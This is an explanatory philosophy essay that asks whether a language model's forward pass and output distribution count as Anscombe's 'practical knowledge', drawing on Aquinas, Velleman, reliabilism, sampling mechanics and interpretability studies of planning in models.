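# Is a language model's forward pass practical knowledge, "the cause of what it understands"?

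## What does it mean for knowledge to cause what it understands?

A language model is a computer program that continues a text. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A further step then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The probabilities, together called the model's output distribution, therefore help to cause what they are probabilities of. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described human action in similar terms in *Intention* (1957), where she argued that a person's knowledge of what she is intentionally doing is "the cause of what it understands". A model's distribution might likewise be knowledge of the kind Anscombe had in mind, or it might be only a cause. The same question arises for the forward pass, the computation behind the distribution, in which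 the network runs once to turn the text so far into scores for the next token.

Anscombe wrote about human agents, and the medieval writers she drew on wrote about God and craftsmen. Applying "the cause of what it understands" to a language model therefore extends the phrase, and whether the extension works depends on what the phrase means. It requires that the knowing itself cause the thing known. Causing something without knowing about it, as fire causes smoke, is not enough, and neither is knowing about something without causing it, as an astronomer knows about eclipses. Most of the difficulty is in explaining how knowing could be a cause in this way.

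### Speculative and practical knowledge

Most knowledge comes from the thing known. A birdwatcher knows that there is a heron on the bank because the heron is there and she has seen it. If the bird were a stork, she would have to say something else to be right. Anscombe, following Thomas Aquinas, calls this kind of knowledge speculative, which here doesn't mean guesswork. The philosopher John Schwenkler, in *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*, finds the assumption that all knowledge is of this kind in the standard lists of sources of knowledge: perception, reason, introspection, memory and testimony.

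Practical knowledge is a person's knowledge of what she is doing, when it helps to bring about or constitute the thing known. In §48 of *Intention*, Anscombe contrasts it with speculative knowledge, which is "derived from the objects known". Practical knowledge in this sense differs from skill. A cook still has the skill of making a soufflé while she is asleep, but her practical knowledge is her knowledge that she is making one now.

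Anscombe thought that modern philosophy had lost this idea. In §32 she blames an "incorrigibly contemplative conception of knowledge", which Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, explains as the view that the facts are always prior to knowledge and determine what a knower may say. This view makes an agent's knowledge of her own action puzzling. Suppose a woman opens a window while a neighbour watches. Both know that she is opening it, the neighbour by looking and the woman in some other way. Anscombe holds that they know the same event. Opening the window simply is making certain movements with a certain result, so to know that one is opening it is to know that this is taking place. She therefore rejects the suggestion that the woman knows something else, perhaps only her intention, and must look, as anyone else would, to learn what happened to the window.

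Anscombe's model case, in §45, is a man who directs the construction of a building that he cannot see and gets no reports from the site. He only gives orders. Anscombe calls his knowledge of what is done practical knowledge, and Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, reads the example as a definition. The director has to settle everything, and in the right order, whereas someone who merely wonders how one might build a house can leave many points open, such as where the stairs should go. Anscombe admits that the case is very improbable and that the director would need a superhuman imagination to keep track of the site without perception. On Özaltun's reading, the case leaves out the body and the eyes, which human agents do need, to show what makes somebody the agent. The workmen carry the doors and pillars, but the director decides what to do next at each step, so the structure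 of the work comes from him.

Anscombe thinks the director can say what the house is like, not only what it is like if the workmen have obeyed him. She gives the example of writing "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. She thinks she could simply say what she was writing, without adding "if my intention is being carried out". Özaltun argues that if the director knew only this conditional claim, he would be no better placed than someone who daydreams about a house that happens, by luck, to exist. But when the workmen obey, the house is as it is because he ordered it so, not by luck.

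The director and the writer also illustrate what Anscombe means by knowledge "without observation". An agent does not find out what she is intentionally doing by watching herself or by inferring it from evidence. People also know without observation how their limbs lie. According to *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'*, Anscombe took this case from Wittgenstein and extended it to intention. She also includes the muscular spasm that one sometimes has on dropping off to sleep. Nobody has such a spasm on purpose, so knowledge is not practical just because it is had without observation.

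### God, the craftsman and the house

Anscombe borrowed the phrase "the cause of what it understands" from *What is happiness*, a question in Aquinas's thirteenth-century theological textbook, the *Summa Theologiae*. In one article of that question, Aquinas considers whether happiness is an activity of the speculative or of the practical intellect. As in all his articles, he first lists objections to the view he will defend, then argues for that view, and finally replies to each objection.

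The borrowed phrase appears in the first objection, as *causa rerum intellectarum* in the Latin that accompanies the English of *The Summa Theologica* (1947). The objector argues that every creature's goal is to become like God, and that human beings resemble God more by the practical intellect, which is "the cause of things understood", than by the speculative intellect, which gets its knowledge from things. The objector concludes that happiness must belong to the practical intellect. Aquinas rejects this conclusion because he thinks that perfect happiness is contemplation. His reply does not dispute the description of the practical intellect. It limits only the likeness to God, which he calls a likeness of proportion. Such a likeness compares two relations, for example that a captain is to a ship what a governor is to a city. The practical intellect is related to what it knows as God is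 related to what He knows, but it does not follow that a human maker has any of God's power.

The formula is a premise that Aquinas gives to an opponent and does not dispute. He argues for the same idea in his own voice earlier in the work, where he asks whether God's knowledge is the cause of things. The idea was applied to God's knowledge long before anyone used it to explain human action. According to Schwenkler, the difficulty for Aquinas was that people usually think of knowing as receiving the form of the thing known, but God depends on nothing outside Himself and so cannot receive anything.

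Earlier writers had already held that things depend on God's knowledge of them. Augustine held that creatures exist because God knows them, not the other way round. Averroes (Ibn Rushd) held that human knowledge arises and changes along with its object, while God's knowledge causes its object. Maimonides argued that if God drew His knowledge from things, it would be changing and plural. He held instead that things accord with God's knowledge, which has fixed their properties from eternity.

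Aquinas, in *Summa Theologiae*, explains the reversal by comparing God's knowledge of creatures to a craftsman's knowledge of the things he makes. A craftsman works by his intellect, so the form in his intellect, the house as he conceives it, is the principle of what he does, as heat is the principle of heating. Aquinas argues similarly about divine ideas in *Part 1, Question 15*. Since the world did not come about by chance, God's mind must contain a form in whose likeness He made it.

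Aquinas then qualifies the formula. A form in the mind does not produce anything just by being there, because the same knowledge relates to opposites. For example, a builder who knows what holds a wall up also knows what would bring it down. The will settles which of the two he brings about, by giving the form an inclination towards one effect. Even God's knowledge causes things only "in so far as His will is joined to it". So for Aquinas, knowledge causes what it understands only when it is joined with an inclination to produce it.

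Aquinas also uses the house to compare two people's knowledge of it. The builder's knowledge came before the house and is its measure, the standard by which the house counts as right or wrong. A visitor learns about the house from the house itself, so the house is the measure of what he thinks. This difference remains even if the two agree on every detail of the rooms. In the same way, natural things stand between God's knowledge, which measures them, and human knowledge, which they measure.

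On the divine model, God creates without needing any material, whereas a human builder has to reshape existing timber and stone, which can split or sag. Schwenkler concludes that a human agent, unlike God, can be wrong about what she is intentionally doing and may need perception to know it. He thinks her knowledge can still be practical, provided that it actively helps to produce what it represents.

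### Object, mode and end

Aquinas also explains what makes knowledge practical, and he allows for degrees. In the article *Whether God has a speculative knowledge of things?* he uses the example of a builder to distinguish three respects in which knowledge can be speculative or practical.

Knowledge can be practical only if the knower is able to make or do the thing known. A builder can make houses but not stars, so whatever he knows about stars is speculative.

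The mode of a person's knowledge is the way he considers the thing he knows. A builder who defines a house, divides houses into kinds or asks what belongs to a house in general is thinking speculatively about something he could build. He thinks about it practically when he considers it as something to be made. For Aquinas, making means putting a form into matter, so the builder considers how to give these stones the shape of a house.

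Its end is what the thinking is for. A builder may work out how to construct a house only to know how it could be done. His knowledge is then speculative in its end, although its object and mode are practical. If he works it out in order to build, the end is practical too. Anscombe makes a similar distinction between idle practical reasoning, fit for the classroom, and reasoning whose premises are "on active duty".

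| Case | Can the knower make it? | Does he consider how to make it? | Is the aim to make it? | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A builder knows about the stars | No | No | No | Speculative only |
| A builder works out how to build a house, merely to know | Yes | Yes | No | Partly speculative, partly practical |
| A builder defines what a house is, meaning to build one later | Yes | No | Yes | Partly speculative, partly practical |
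| A builder works out how to build a house, in order to build it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Practical |

Aquinas applies the scheme to God and concludes that God's knowledge of Himself is only speculative, since He cannot make Himself. God's knowledge of things He could make but never will is not practical in its end. Evils fall under His practical knowledge, even though He does not make them, because He permits, prevents or directs them, just as diseases fall under a physician's practical knowledge because he cures them.

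In a reply in the same article, Aquinas denies that speculative knowledge must be derived from its objects, which is how Anscombe distinguishes it from practical knowledge. He argues that speculative knowledge comes from things only in so far as it is human, and that God's knowledge of created things is speculative in its mode even though God learned nothing from them. So for Aquinas, knowledge that isn't derived from its object is not thereby practical in every respect. That depends on whether the knower could produce the thing, considers it as something to produce, and does so in order to produce it.

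Schwenkler uses two of these respects, the object and the end, to explain what is special about an agent's knowledge of her own action. Anscombe reported Wittgenstein's example of leaves that say "now I'll go this way", "now I'll go that way" as the wind blows them about. Even if the leaves are right every time, they lack practical knowledge of where they are going, because they have no power over it. A cook's knowledge that she is holding an egg is speculative for the same reason. She needs that knowledge to crack an egg intentionally, but nothing she does can make something an egg.

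Power over the object is not enough either. In Anscombe's example of something voluntary but not intentional, someone pushes a man and he slides down a bank; he could stop himself, but he is enjoying it and lets it go on. He knows that he is sliding, but his knowledge is not directed at keeping the slide going. He might even work out how to shift his weight to slide further, with no intention of doing it. That knowledge would be practical in its mode but still not directed at action. On Schwenkler's reading, the knowledge has to be for the sake of acting in just the way it represents.

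### The shopper's list and the detective's list

Anscombe's best-known example illustrates that difference in aim. A man goes round a town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down everything he buys. By the end, the two lists may contain exactly the same words.

If the detective has written "butter" but the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record, and he corrects it by crossing out the word. But if the man's shopping list has "butter" on it, the list is correct and the mistake is in what he bought. It would be absurd for him to correct that mistake by changing the list. Anscombe adds that it makes no difference whether he wrote the list himself, as an expression of intention, or his wife gave it to him as an order. Both kinds of list have the same relation to the shopping, which the detective's record does not share.

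She limits the test to cases where the disagreement between list and basket, "and this alone", constitutes a mistake. A shopper who could not find any butter, ran out of money or decided that margarine would do has not made a mistake of this kind, even though his basket does not match his list.

Philosophers now often call this contrast a difference in "direction of fit", as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* does. The detective fits his list to the basket, while the shopper is supposed to fit the basket to his list. Schwenkler thinks this label misses something, because the shopper's list also directs what he does. If the shopper reaches into the display case and comes to believe he has picked up margarine, he will put it back and look for butter, unless he has changed his mind. If he still believes it is butter, he will put it in the basket. His knowledge of what he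 is doing guides the action. If he had picked up the packet just to see what it was, the same discovery would have changed only his opinion.

A written list is not itself knowledge, and a wife's order is not her husband's knowledge of what he buys. Anscombe introduces practical knowledge with the shopping list example, which shows where a mistake would lie. In §45 she cites a remark by Theophrastus, Aristotle's pupil, that in such cases the mistake is one of performance and not of judgement. If she sets out to write a sentence on the board with her eyes shut and the chalk fails, she has failed to write, but she has not misread any evidence.

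Özaltun argues that Anscombe is only making fun of the thought that the writer's knowledge survives the failure and was therefore never knowledge of what happens on the board. Nobody can know what the writer wrote if she wrote nothing. Theophrastus's remark adds that an agent can fall short of knowledge by failing to bring the facts about, as well as by judging them wrongly. This view is demanding because it requires an agent's knowledge to match the facts without being derived from them. It also leaves room for Donald Davidson's objection that a man can mean to produce a pile of readable carbon copies, and succeed, without knowing at the time that he is succeeding. Schwenkler, unlike Anscombe, accepts that people can do things intentionally without knowing that they are doing them.

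### Two kinds of cause

"Cause" in the phrase "the cause of what it understands" has more than one possible meaning, and two of Aristotle's kinds of cause matter here. An efficient cause starts a change, as a push starts a ball rolling downhill. A formal cause makes a thing the kind of thing it is. For example, chalk marks on a blackboard are a sentence because they have a meaning, and the same marks without a meaning would not be a sentence.

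If knowledge is an efficient cause of action, it works roughly as Thomas Hobbes described in the seventeenth century. A thought of where to go or what to say comes first, as a small motion inside the body, and the visible movement follows from it. Anscombe's interpreters have more often taken her to mean a formal cause, which Schwenkler explains with the example of a cook named Vashti. Asked why she is moving her hand downward, Vashti answers that she is cracking an egg. She is cracking it to make a soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. Her answers put her actions into a means-end order, in which she does one thing in order to do another.

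The "because" in these answers is unlike the one about the tree. Moving her hand is Vashti's means of making a soufflé, not something the soufflé-making causes. An observer could not find this order of means and ends in the movements alone, since somebody else might move in the same way while making an omelette or lunch. Vashti could crack an egg by accident, but she could not move her hand *in order to* crack it without some understanding that this was what she was doing. In Anscombe's view, what happens would not count as carrying out an intention without this knowledge, so the knowledge is no "mere extra feature" of events that would otherwise have the same description.

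Vashti's case also shows why Anscombe always speaks of an action as intentional "under a description". The same behaviour has many true descriptions, and it may be intentional under one but not another. A man sawing a plank may say, when asked why, that he did not know he was sawing it, in which case he was not sawing it intentionally. In Newstead's example, a person knows that she is raising her arm but has no idea which muscles are contracting. In another of Anscombe's cases, a man works a pump, and his moving arm happens to cast a shadow like a face on a rockery. He may notice the shadow, but he is not pumping in order to cast it, so his knowledge of it is speculative, like a passer-by's. A person can thus have practical knowledge of an action under one description, speculative knowledge of it under a second, and no knowledge of it under a third.

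Interpreters still disagree over which kind of cause Anscombe meant. *Practical Knowledge*, a chapter on §§44–48 of her book, argues that she meant both.

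## What in a forward pass causes the next token?

Whichever kind of cause Anscombe meant, her phrase can apply to a language model only if something in the model could be the knowledge. Several things help produce each token in different ways. Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "He went to the shop and bought some".

### From text to scores

The program first splits the sentence into tokens and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe embeddings as generic at first, so "it" starts with the same numbers in every sentence. A stack of layers then revises these numbers to reflect the surrounding text. A mechanism called attention calculates how relevant other tokens are to a given token and mixes in information from them accordingly. In "The student chose the class because it was easy",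 for example, the numbers for "it" come to carry information about the class. In a model that writes from left to right, each token can take in information only from the tokens before it.

The lists of numbers that the layers produce are the model's internal states. In the early layers, the state at the word "some" encodes little more than the word itself. By the last layer, it contains what the network needs to score the next token. The forward pass ends by multiplying this state by a fixed table of numbers, which gives a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. The forward pass involves no chance, so the same text always gives the same logits as long as the network's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same.

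### From scores to a token

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, give a version with a temperature setting, written τ. If uᵢ is the logit of token i, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Taking exp makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1.

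A model with a vocabulary of only three tokens, "butter", "margarine" and "jam", might assign them logits of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the logits, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same result.

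Temperature widens or narrows these gaps. At a temperature of 0.5, the logits become 4, 2 and 0 before the softmax, and the probabilities are about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At 10, the three tokens are almost equally likely. Whoever runs the model sets the temperature; the network does not compute it.

The program can draw a token by laying the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picking a random point. At temperature 1, "butter" covers 0 to 0.665, "margarine" covers 0.665 to 0.910, and "jam" covers the rest. If the point is 0.50, the program adds "butter" to the sentence, and the next forward pass starts from "He went to the shop and bought some butter".

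The table shows what happens to the token if someone keeps the random draw the same but lowers the temperature or adds 2 to the logit of "margarine".

| Logits for butter, margarine, jam | Temperature | Probabilities | Token at a draw of 0.50 | Token at a draw of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | butter | margarine |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | butter | butter |
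| 2, 3, 0 | 1 | 0.259, 0.705, 0.035 | margarine | margarine |

At a draw of 0.50, adding 2 to the logit of "margarine" changes the token from "butter" to "margarine", so the distribution affects what the model writes. But the distribution alone does not determine the token, because with the original distribution a draw of 0.70 picks "margarine". At that draw, lowering the temperature changes the token back to "butter", even though the forward pass computed the same logits.

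A program can also skip the random draw and always take the most probable token, which Jurafsky and Martin call greedy decoding. The logits alone then determine the token, and all that matters is which one is highest. They say people do not use this method with large models in practice because it produces generic and often repetitive text.

### A cause that does not settle its effect

On Anscombe's view, the distribution can cause the token even if it leaves open which token comes next. In *Causality and determination* (2002, reprinted from 1971), she argues that necessity is not part of what "cause" means and that causality consists in an effect's deriving from its cause. Steward (2022), in *What does causality have to do with necessity?*, discusses Anscombe's example of someone who catches a contagious disease after a single contact with a person who has it. The patient can know that the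 contact made her ill, even if no doctor could have said beforehand whether she would catch the disease. The word "butter" derives from the distribution in a similar way, although another word might have come from the same distribution.

Steward considers the reply that the contact was only part of the cause, and that the illness may have been inevitable given everything else that mattered, such as how long the contact lasted and whether the patient had been vaccinated. Anscombe thinks this is a mere assumption about illnesses. For a language model, however, the logits, the temperature and the draw together leave only one possible token. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) likewise describes the next token as a deterministic function of the prompt, the model and random noise from outside.

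The network alone still doesn't determine the next token. Its distribution gives some probability to each of the three words, and a random number selects one. Aquinas's builder, by contrast, has a particular house in mind, and his will settles what he builds.

"The same draw" needs a careful definition. Suppose someone adds 2 to the logit of "jam" instead. The probabilities become about 0.422, 0.155 and 0.422, and a draw of 0.50 now picks "margarine", even though "margarine" is no more likely relative to "butter" than before. The draw picks it only because its stretch of the line lies between the other two.

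Researchers avoid this problem with the Gumbel-max trick. The program adds a separate random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. If the random numbers stay fixed, raising the logit of "jam" can change the chosen token from "butter" to "jam", but not from "butter" to "margarine". *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this property counterfactual stability.

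The trick makes it possible to ask what one particular text would have been if something in the model had been different. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this from asking how changing a model affects its outputs in general. Its method infers random numbers that could have produced a given text, then uses the same numbers with the changed model. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies a similar method to student writing. The researchers change the score specified in the prompt and reuse the random numbers, so that the new version stays close to the old one.

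### Changing an internal state

Adding 2 to a logit changes only the end of a forward pass. To test whether an earlier internal state matters, researchers change it and let the rest of the computation run. *PatchLens* (2026) explains one such method, activation patching, with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers rerun the Colosseum prompt, replacing the state at one layer and position with the state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that state was enough to produce the shift. If nothing changes, the information that distinguishes the two prompts was somewhere else. A correlation between a pattern in a state and a certain output would be weaker evidence, because the network might never use the pattern.

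Researchers at the AI company Anthropic used a more selective method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated a direction in the model's internal states. Moving a state in that direction makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to produce that token immediately or later. A direction can therefore be active when the model is not about to write its token.

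One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the model's answer, "8". The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the states and left everything else unchanged. The model's top answer became "6".

They repeated the test on 50 questions that each depended on one unstated step, and chose the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with each of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

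The direction for "spider" might have contained some of the answer "8", so exchanging it might have inserted the new answer directly. To check this, the researchers also exchanged the answers themselves. Exchanging the unstated step took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, by a median of about 17%. If both exchanges had worked in the same way, they should have taken effect at the same depth.

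The researchers also tested on 90 questions whether these word directions mattered more than the rest of the state. They measured each unstated concept by a different method and split the result into a part made up of word directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part produced the predicted answer in 61% of trials, although that part usually explained only 10–15% of the variance in the measurement. Swapping the remainder produced that answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they held the relevant word directions at their original values.

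These results are good evidence that a state involving "spider" helps to cause the answer "8" through the step on which the answer depends. Other outputs do not depend on such states in the same way. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while a model was processing a Spanish passage, the model named the wrong language if asked but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The trials also measured only which answer was most probable, and the token is sampled after that.

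### Five candidates for the model's knowledge

The practical knowledge, if there is any, might be the weights, the internal states, the distribution, the sampled token or the whole run of generation. Causing something without knowing about it is not enough, so what each of these represents matters as well as what it causes. According to Millière and Buckner, most theories of representation require a state to carry information about a thing and the system to use that information. The state must also be able to misrepresent the thing. For example, if a bee triggers the state a frog uses to detect flies, that should count as mistaking the bee for a fly, not as correctly detecting "a fly or a bee".

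The model's weights are the same for every text it continues. They help cause every token, so they cannot by themselves explain why this one is "butter". They may store general associations, such as the one between Paris and France, but they hold nothing about the particular sentence. In this respect they resemble a cook's skill more than her knowledge of what she is making now.

Internal states vary with the text. They cause the logits, and they can also affect much later words, because attention lets later positions draw on earlier ones. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers told a model that a thought might have been implanted in it, and inserted the direction for "lightning" into its states for the user's message. The model wrote "lightning" only later in its reply, when it reported what it had detected.

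Some internal states also seem to represent things. Millière and Buckner give the example of a state from which researchers can tell whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If removing this information makes the model choose the wrong form of the verb, the model was using it. If the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and changing the state from "plural" to "singular" corrects the verb, that is some evidence that the state had misrepresented the subject. Millière and Buckner add that this conclusion also needs a theory of what the state is supposed to represent. Their example concerns a subject already in the text, so it leaves open whether any state represents the next word as something the model is about to write.

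The network's last contribution before the draw is the distribution, but it is unclear what its probabilities represent. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates the problem with a coin biased towards heads. A model's probability for "heads" might be meant to match how often "heads" appears at that point in texts, or how often the coin lands heads. If the aim is the best single guess, the probability should be 1. The 0.665 for "butter" could likewise be about how writers continue such sentences, what shoppers buy, or which answer is best. These can differ. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow one.

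Even if the probabilities are about what the man bought, the model assigns them to strings of tokens, not to purchases. "Butter" and "salted butter" could describe the same purchase, but the model gives each its own probability. Millière and Buckner describe a "bridging problem" between the probability of a token and a degree of belief that something is true. In addition, a program that uses the Gumbel-max trick can choose a token from the logits and random numbers without computing the distribution. The probabilities then only summarise how often the program would choose each token.

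The sampled token is an effect of the distribution and a cause of later forward passes, which take it as input. If someone else had put the same token in the text (called prefill), the next forward pass would produce the same logits. The word "butter" has a meaning in English, so the token plainly represents something, at least to a reader, but it is more natural to think of the token as the thing known than as the knowledge of it.

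A model generates text by alternating forward passes with draws until the text is complete. The probability of the complete text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If "butter" has a probability of 0.665 and "and" then has a probability of 0.2, the two together have a probability of 0.133. Calculating this number requires combining the results of two forward passes.

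A run might also represent where the text is heading, and researchers have looked for such a representation in rhyming couplets. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes states that researchers can use to predict the coming rhyme from states that change the rhyme when researchers replace them. Only the second kind has been shown to help cause the rhyme. Anthropic's researchers found an example in a couplet whose first line ended in "night". The direction for "fight" was active before the model began the second line. When they replaced it with the direction for "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

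Other studies suggest that this depends on the model. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) changed the states connected with the rhyme. This affected the earlier words more than ordinary sampling did in models with 8 and 14 billion weights, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports a negative result on open models. When the researchers pushed a model towards a certain word throughout a line, the word appeared in 1,545 lines and was the first word in 1,540 of them, but the push never redirected the rhyme.

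Even in a model that prepares its rhymes in advance, the run includes the random draws used to choose each word, and these carry no information about the text. Calling the whole run knowledge means counting the draws as part of that knowledge. If we count only what the network computes, then each word depends partly on something outside the knowledge.

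## Is a prediction that makes itself true practical knowledge?

A model's output distribution exists before the next token, helps to cause it and is not derived from it. If "cause" in Anscombe's phrase means efficient cause, the distribution already looks much like practical knowledge. The random draw that selects the token comes from outside the network, but people also depend on things outside themselves to do what they intend. In Anscombe's examples, the writer with her eyes shut needs chalk that works, and the director needs workmen who obey.

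The resemblance is closer if, as one theory holds, an intention is a kind of prediction and people act by making their predictions about themselves come true.

### Intentions as self-fulfilling beliefs

David Velleman, the American philosopher who developed the theory, shared Anscombe's interest in what agents know but disliked her account of it. Schwenkler quotes his complaint that practical knowledge, as she describes it, appears "not just causally perverse but epistemically mysterious", and adds that Velleman later softened this judgement. The complaint may arise because a belief that produces its own object can look like wishful thinking, unlike the birdwatcher's belief, which the heron caused. It is also unclear what entitles an agent to such a belief if she has neither observed her action nor inferred it from evidence.

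Velleman treats an intention as a belief about what one is going to do. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Velleman on Intention*, the belief must bring about its own truth, be motivated by a desire for it to come true, and represent itself as a belief of this kind. The desire condition rules out cases like the insomniac who believes that he will not get to sleep. His worry keeps him awake, so the belief makes itself true, but he does not intend to lie awake.

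In *Practical Reflection* (1989), Velleman explains how a belief could move someone to act. He imagines someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly can't remember what he is doing there and stops until he remembers. Velleman thinks people want to know what they are doing, and that this gives them a motive to do what they expect to do. If a woman who expects to walk to the library turned into a café instead, she would no longer understand what she was doing. Her expectation and her wish to understand herself together lead her to go to the library.

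On this account, the causation is not perverse, because beliefs and desires are efficient causes of the usual sort. Velleman also has an answer about evidence. Suppose a diner will have whatever she expects for lunch. She has no evidence yet that she will have soup, but she knows that if she comes to expect soup, she will be right. The same is true of salad. The lecture notes *Velleman* explain that a person in this position can correctly affirm any of several incompatible propositions, since whichever one she affirms will come true. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom and thinks it explains much of what people mean when they say the future is open.

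Critics object that the diner must form her belief before it can make itself true, so she forms it without justification, even if it acquires one in the same instant. Velleman can reply that she knew in advance that the belief would be true if she formed it. This is a fair reply, but that knowledge supports the belief about soup and the belief about salad equally. She needs something other than evidence to choose between them, and for Velleman it is desire. In a language model, training determines which distribution the network computes and a random number determines which token the program draws from it, and neither is obviously a desire.

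Other philosophers deny that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it. Michael Bratman's example is a man who intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home but knows that he is absent-minded and may go straight past. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes respond that Bratman then has trouble explaining how people use intentions to coordinate their plans, which would be difficult if they did not expect to do what they intend. The notes add that he has trouble explaining why it is irrational to have intentions that conflict with each other or with one's beliefs, which is easy to understand if intentions are beliefs.

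Ratoff (2023), in *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, asks whether all practical deliberation might be a special kind of theoretical calculation. He acknowledges that common sense separates the two, since the first is about what to do and the second is about what to believe. If there were no deep difference between them, the fact that a language model only makes predictions would not show that it cannot act.

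But Velleman explains intentional action by a mental state of intention, and Anscombe does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a deep opposition between these two kinds of theory. A model that satisfied Velleman's definition would have practical knowledge as he reconstructs it, but Anscombe might not recognise it as practical knowledge.

### A dependable link from intention to action

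Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, offers a simpler way to connect causing with knowing. According to reliabilists, a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a process that dependably produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can give any evidence for it. Newstead sets out three conditions under which a reliabilist could say that an agent knows what she is going to do:

1. The agent intends to do something in certain circumstances.
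2. In circumstances like these, an intention of this type reliably causes the action unless something intervenes.
3. The agent is aware of her intention and of the circumstances.

Someone who intends to raise her arm normally does, so she can know that she will. If her motor nerves were severed, her intention would no longer lead to the movement. Newstead includes the condition about awareness because practical knowledge seems to be first-personal, meaning that the agent knows the action as her own.

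A forward pass could meet the first two conditions if a state that favours "butter" can stand in for an intention to write it. With greedy decoding, the state leads to "butter" every time. At temperature 1, it does so about two thirds of the time, so it is less dependable than a healthy arm. The awareness condition is harder to meet because the step from logits to token doesn't require the model to be aware of what its states favour. A reliabilist could drop that condition, but a thermostat would meet the other two, since its setting dependably brings about the temperature it specifies.

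Newstead also discusses a more careful version by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, who compares action with perception. Someone who seems to see a table may assume that there is one unless she has reason to suspect an illusion. Similarly, someone who intends to raise her arm may assume that it is going up, unless, say, she was recently paralysed and is unsure of her powers. Newstead thinks this is an improvement because it treats an agent's knowledge as a default that can fail, rather than as immune to every sceptical doubt. But it covers only actions already under way. A teacher who has planned what to write on the board knows what she is going to write before she starts, and Peacocke's account does not explain how. A distribution also comes before its token, so the account would have to be extended in the same way to cover it.

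Newstead's main criticism is that reliabilists treat an intention and an action as separate events, with the intention regularly causing the action. Anscombe thinks the connection is closer. If people who supposedly intended to open windows hardly ever opened them, we would have no grounds for calling their state an intention to open windows. For her, it is "necessarily the rare exception" for someone to be wrong about what he is doing, at least under the more immediate descriptions of it. In *Anscombe on Practical Knowledge*, Bishago (2017) considers the reliabilist approach basically right but incomplete, because it leaves out the idea that practical knowledge is a formal cause.

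### Actions as beliefs that bring themselves about

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, applies a similar idea to language models. Its author wrote it in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, with Richard Ngo as mentor. The post presents language models as systems that try to reduce their prediction error, with no separate goal or reward to maximise. What they write affects the world, which in turn affects what they read.

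The post defines an action as a belief that is more likely to be true if the predictor holds it. "I grab that glass of water" is an action because the speaker grabs the glass whenever he believes it. A goal is a belief that the predictor considers probable and that depends on its actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal. "The sun will rise" is not a goal because it doesn't depend on what the speaker does, and "I will freeze" is not one because he thinks it unlikely.

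The simple definition of an action is too broad, as the post notes. Believing that I will be hydrated also makes hydration more likely, because it leads me to drink, but being hydrated is a result of drinking, not a further action. The post therefore restricts actions to a smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs that stands between the predictor's other beliefs and its actuator, the part that moves things. Once we know which beliefs in this set the predictor has, knowing its other beliefs doesn't help us further predict what the actuator will do. The set includes the belief about grabbing the glass but not the belief about being hydrated.

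This repair separates actions from their results, but it may not exclude the insomniac's belief that he will lie awake. That belief makes itself true and carries information about what his body will do, so it might well belong to the set. Velleman can exclude it because the insomniac does not want to stay awake, but the post's account does not include desires. The definition of a goal has a similar gap. If a man who is drinking heavily expects a headache tomorrow, and the headache depends on what he does tonight, the definition counts the headache as one of his goals even though he does not want it.

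The post also considers a goal that looks improbable at first, winning an Olympic medal. Most medallists probably did not expect one when they took up their sport. The author suggests that a strong built-in bias towards "I will win a medal" could make an athlete's other beliefs, including those about training and diet, adjust to it. This bias might partly function as a desire, but the author says the approach still lacks a full mathematical model.

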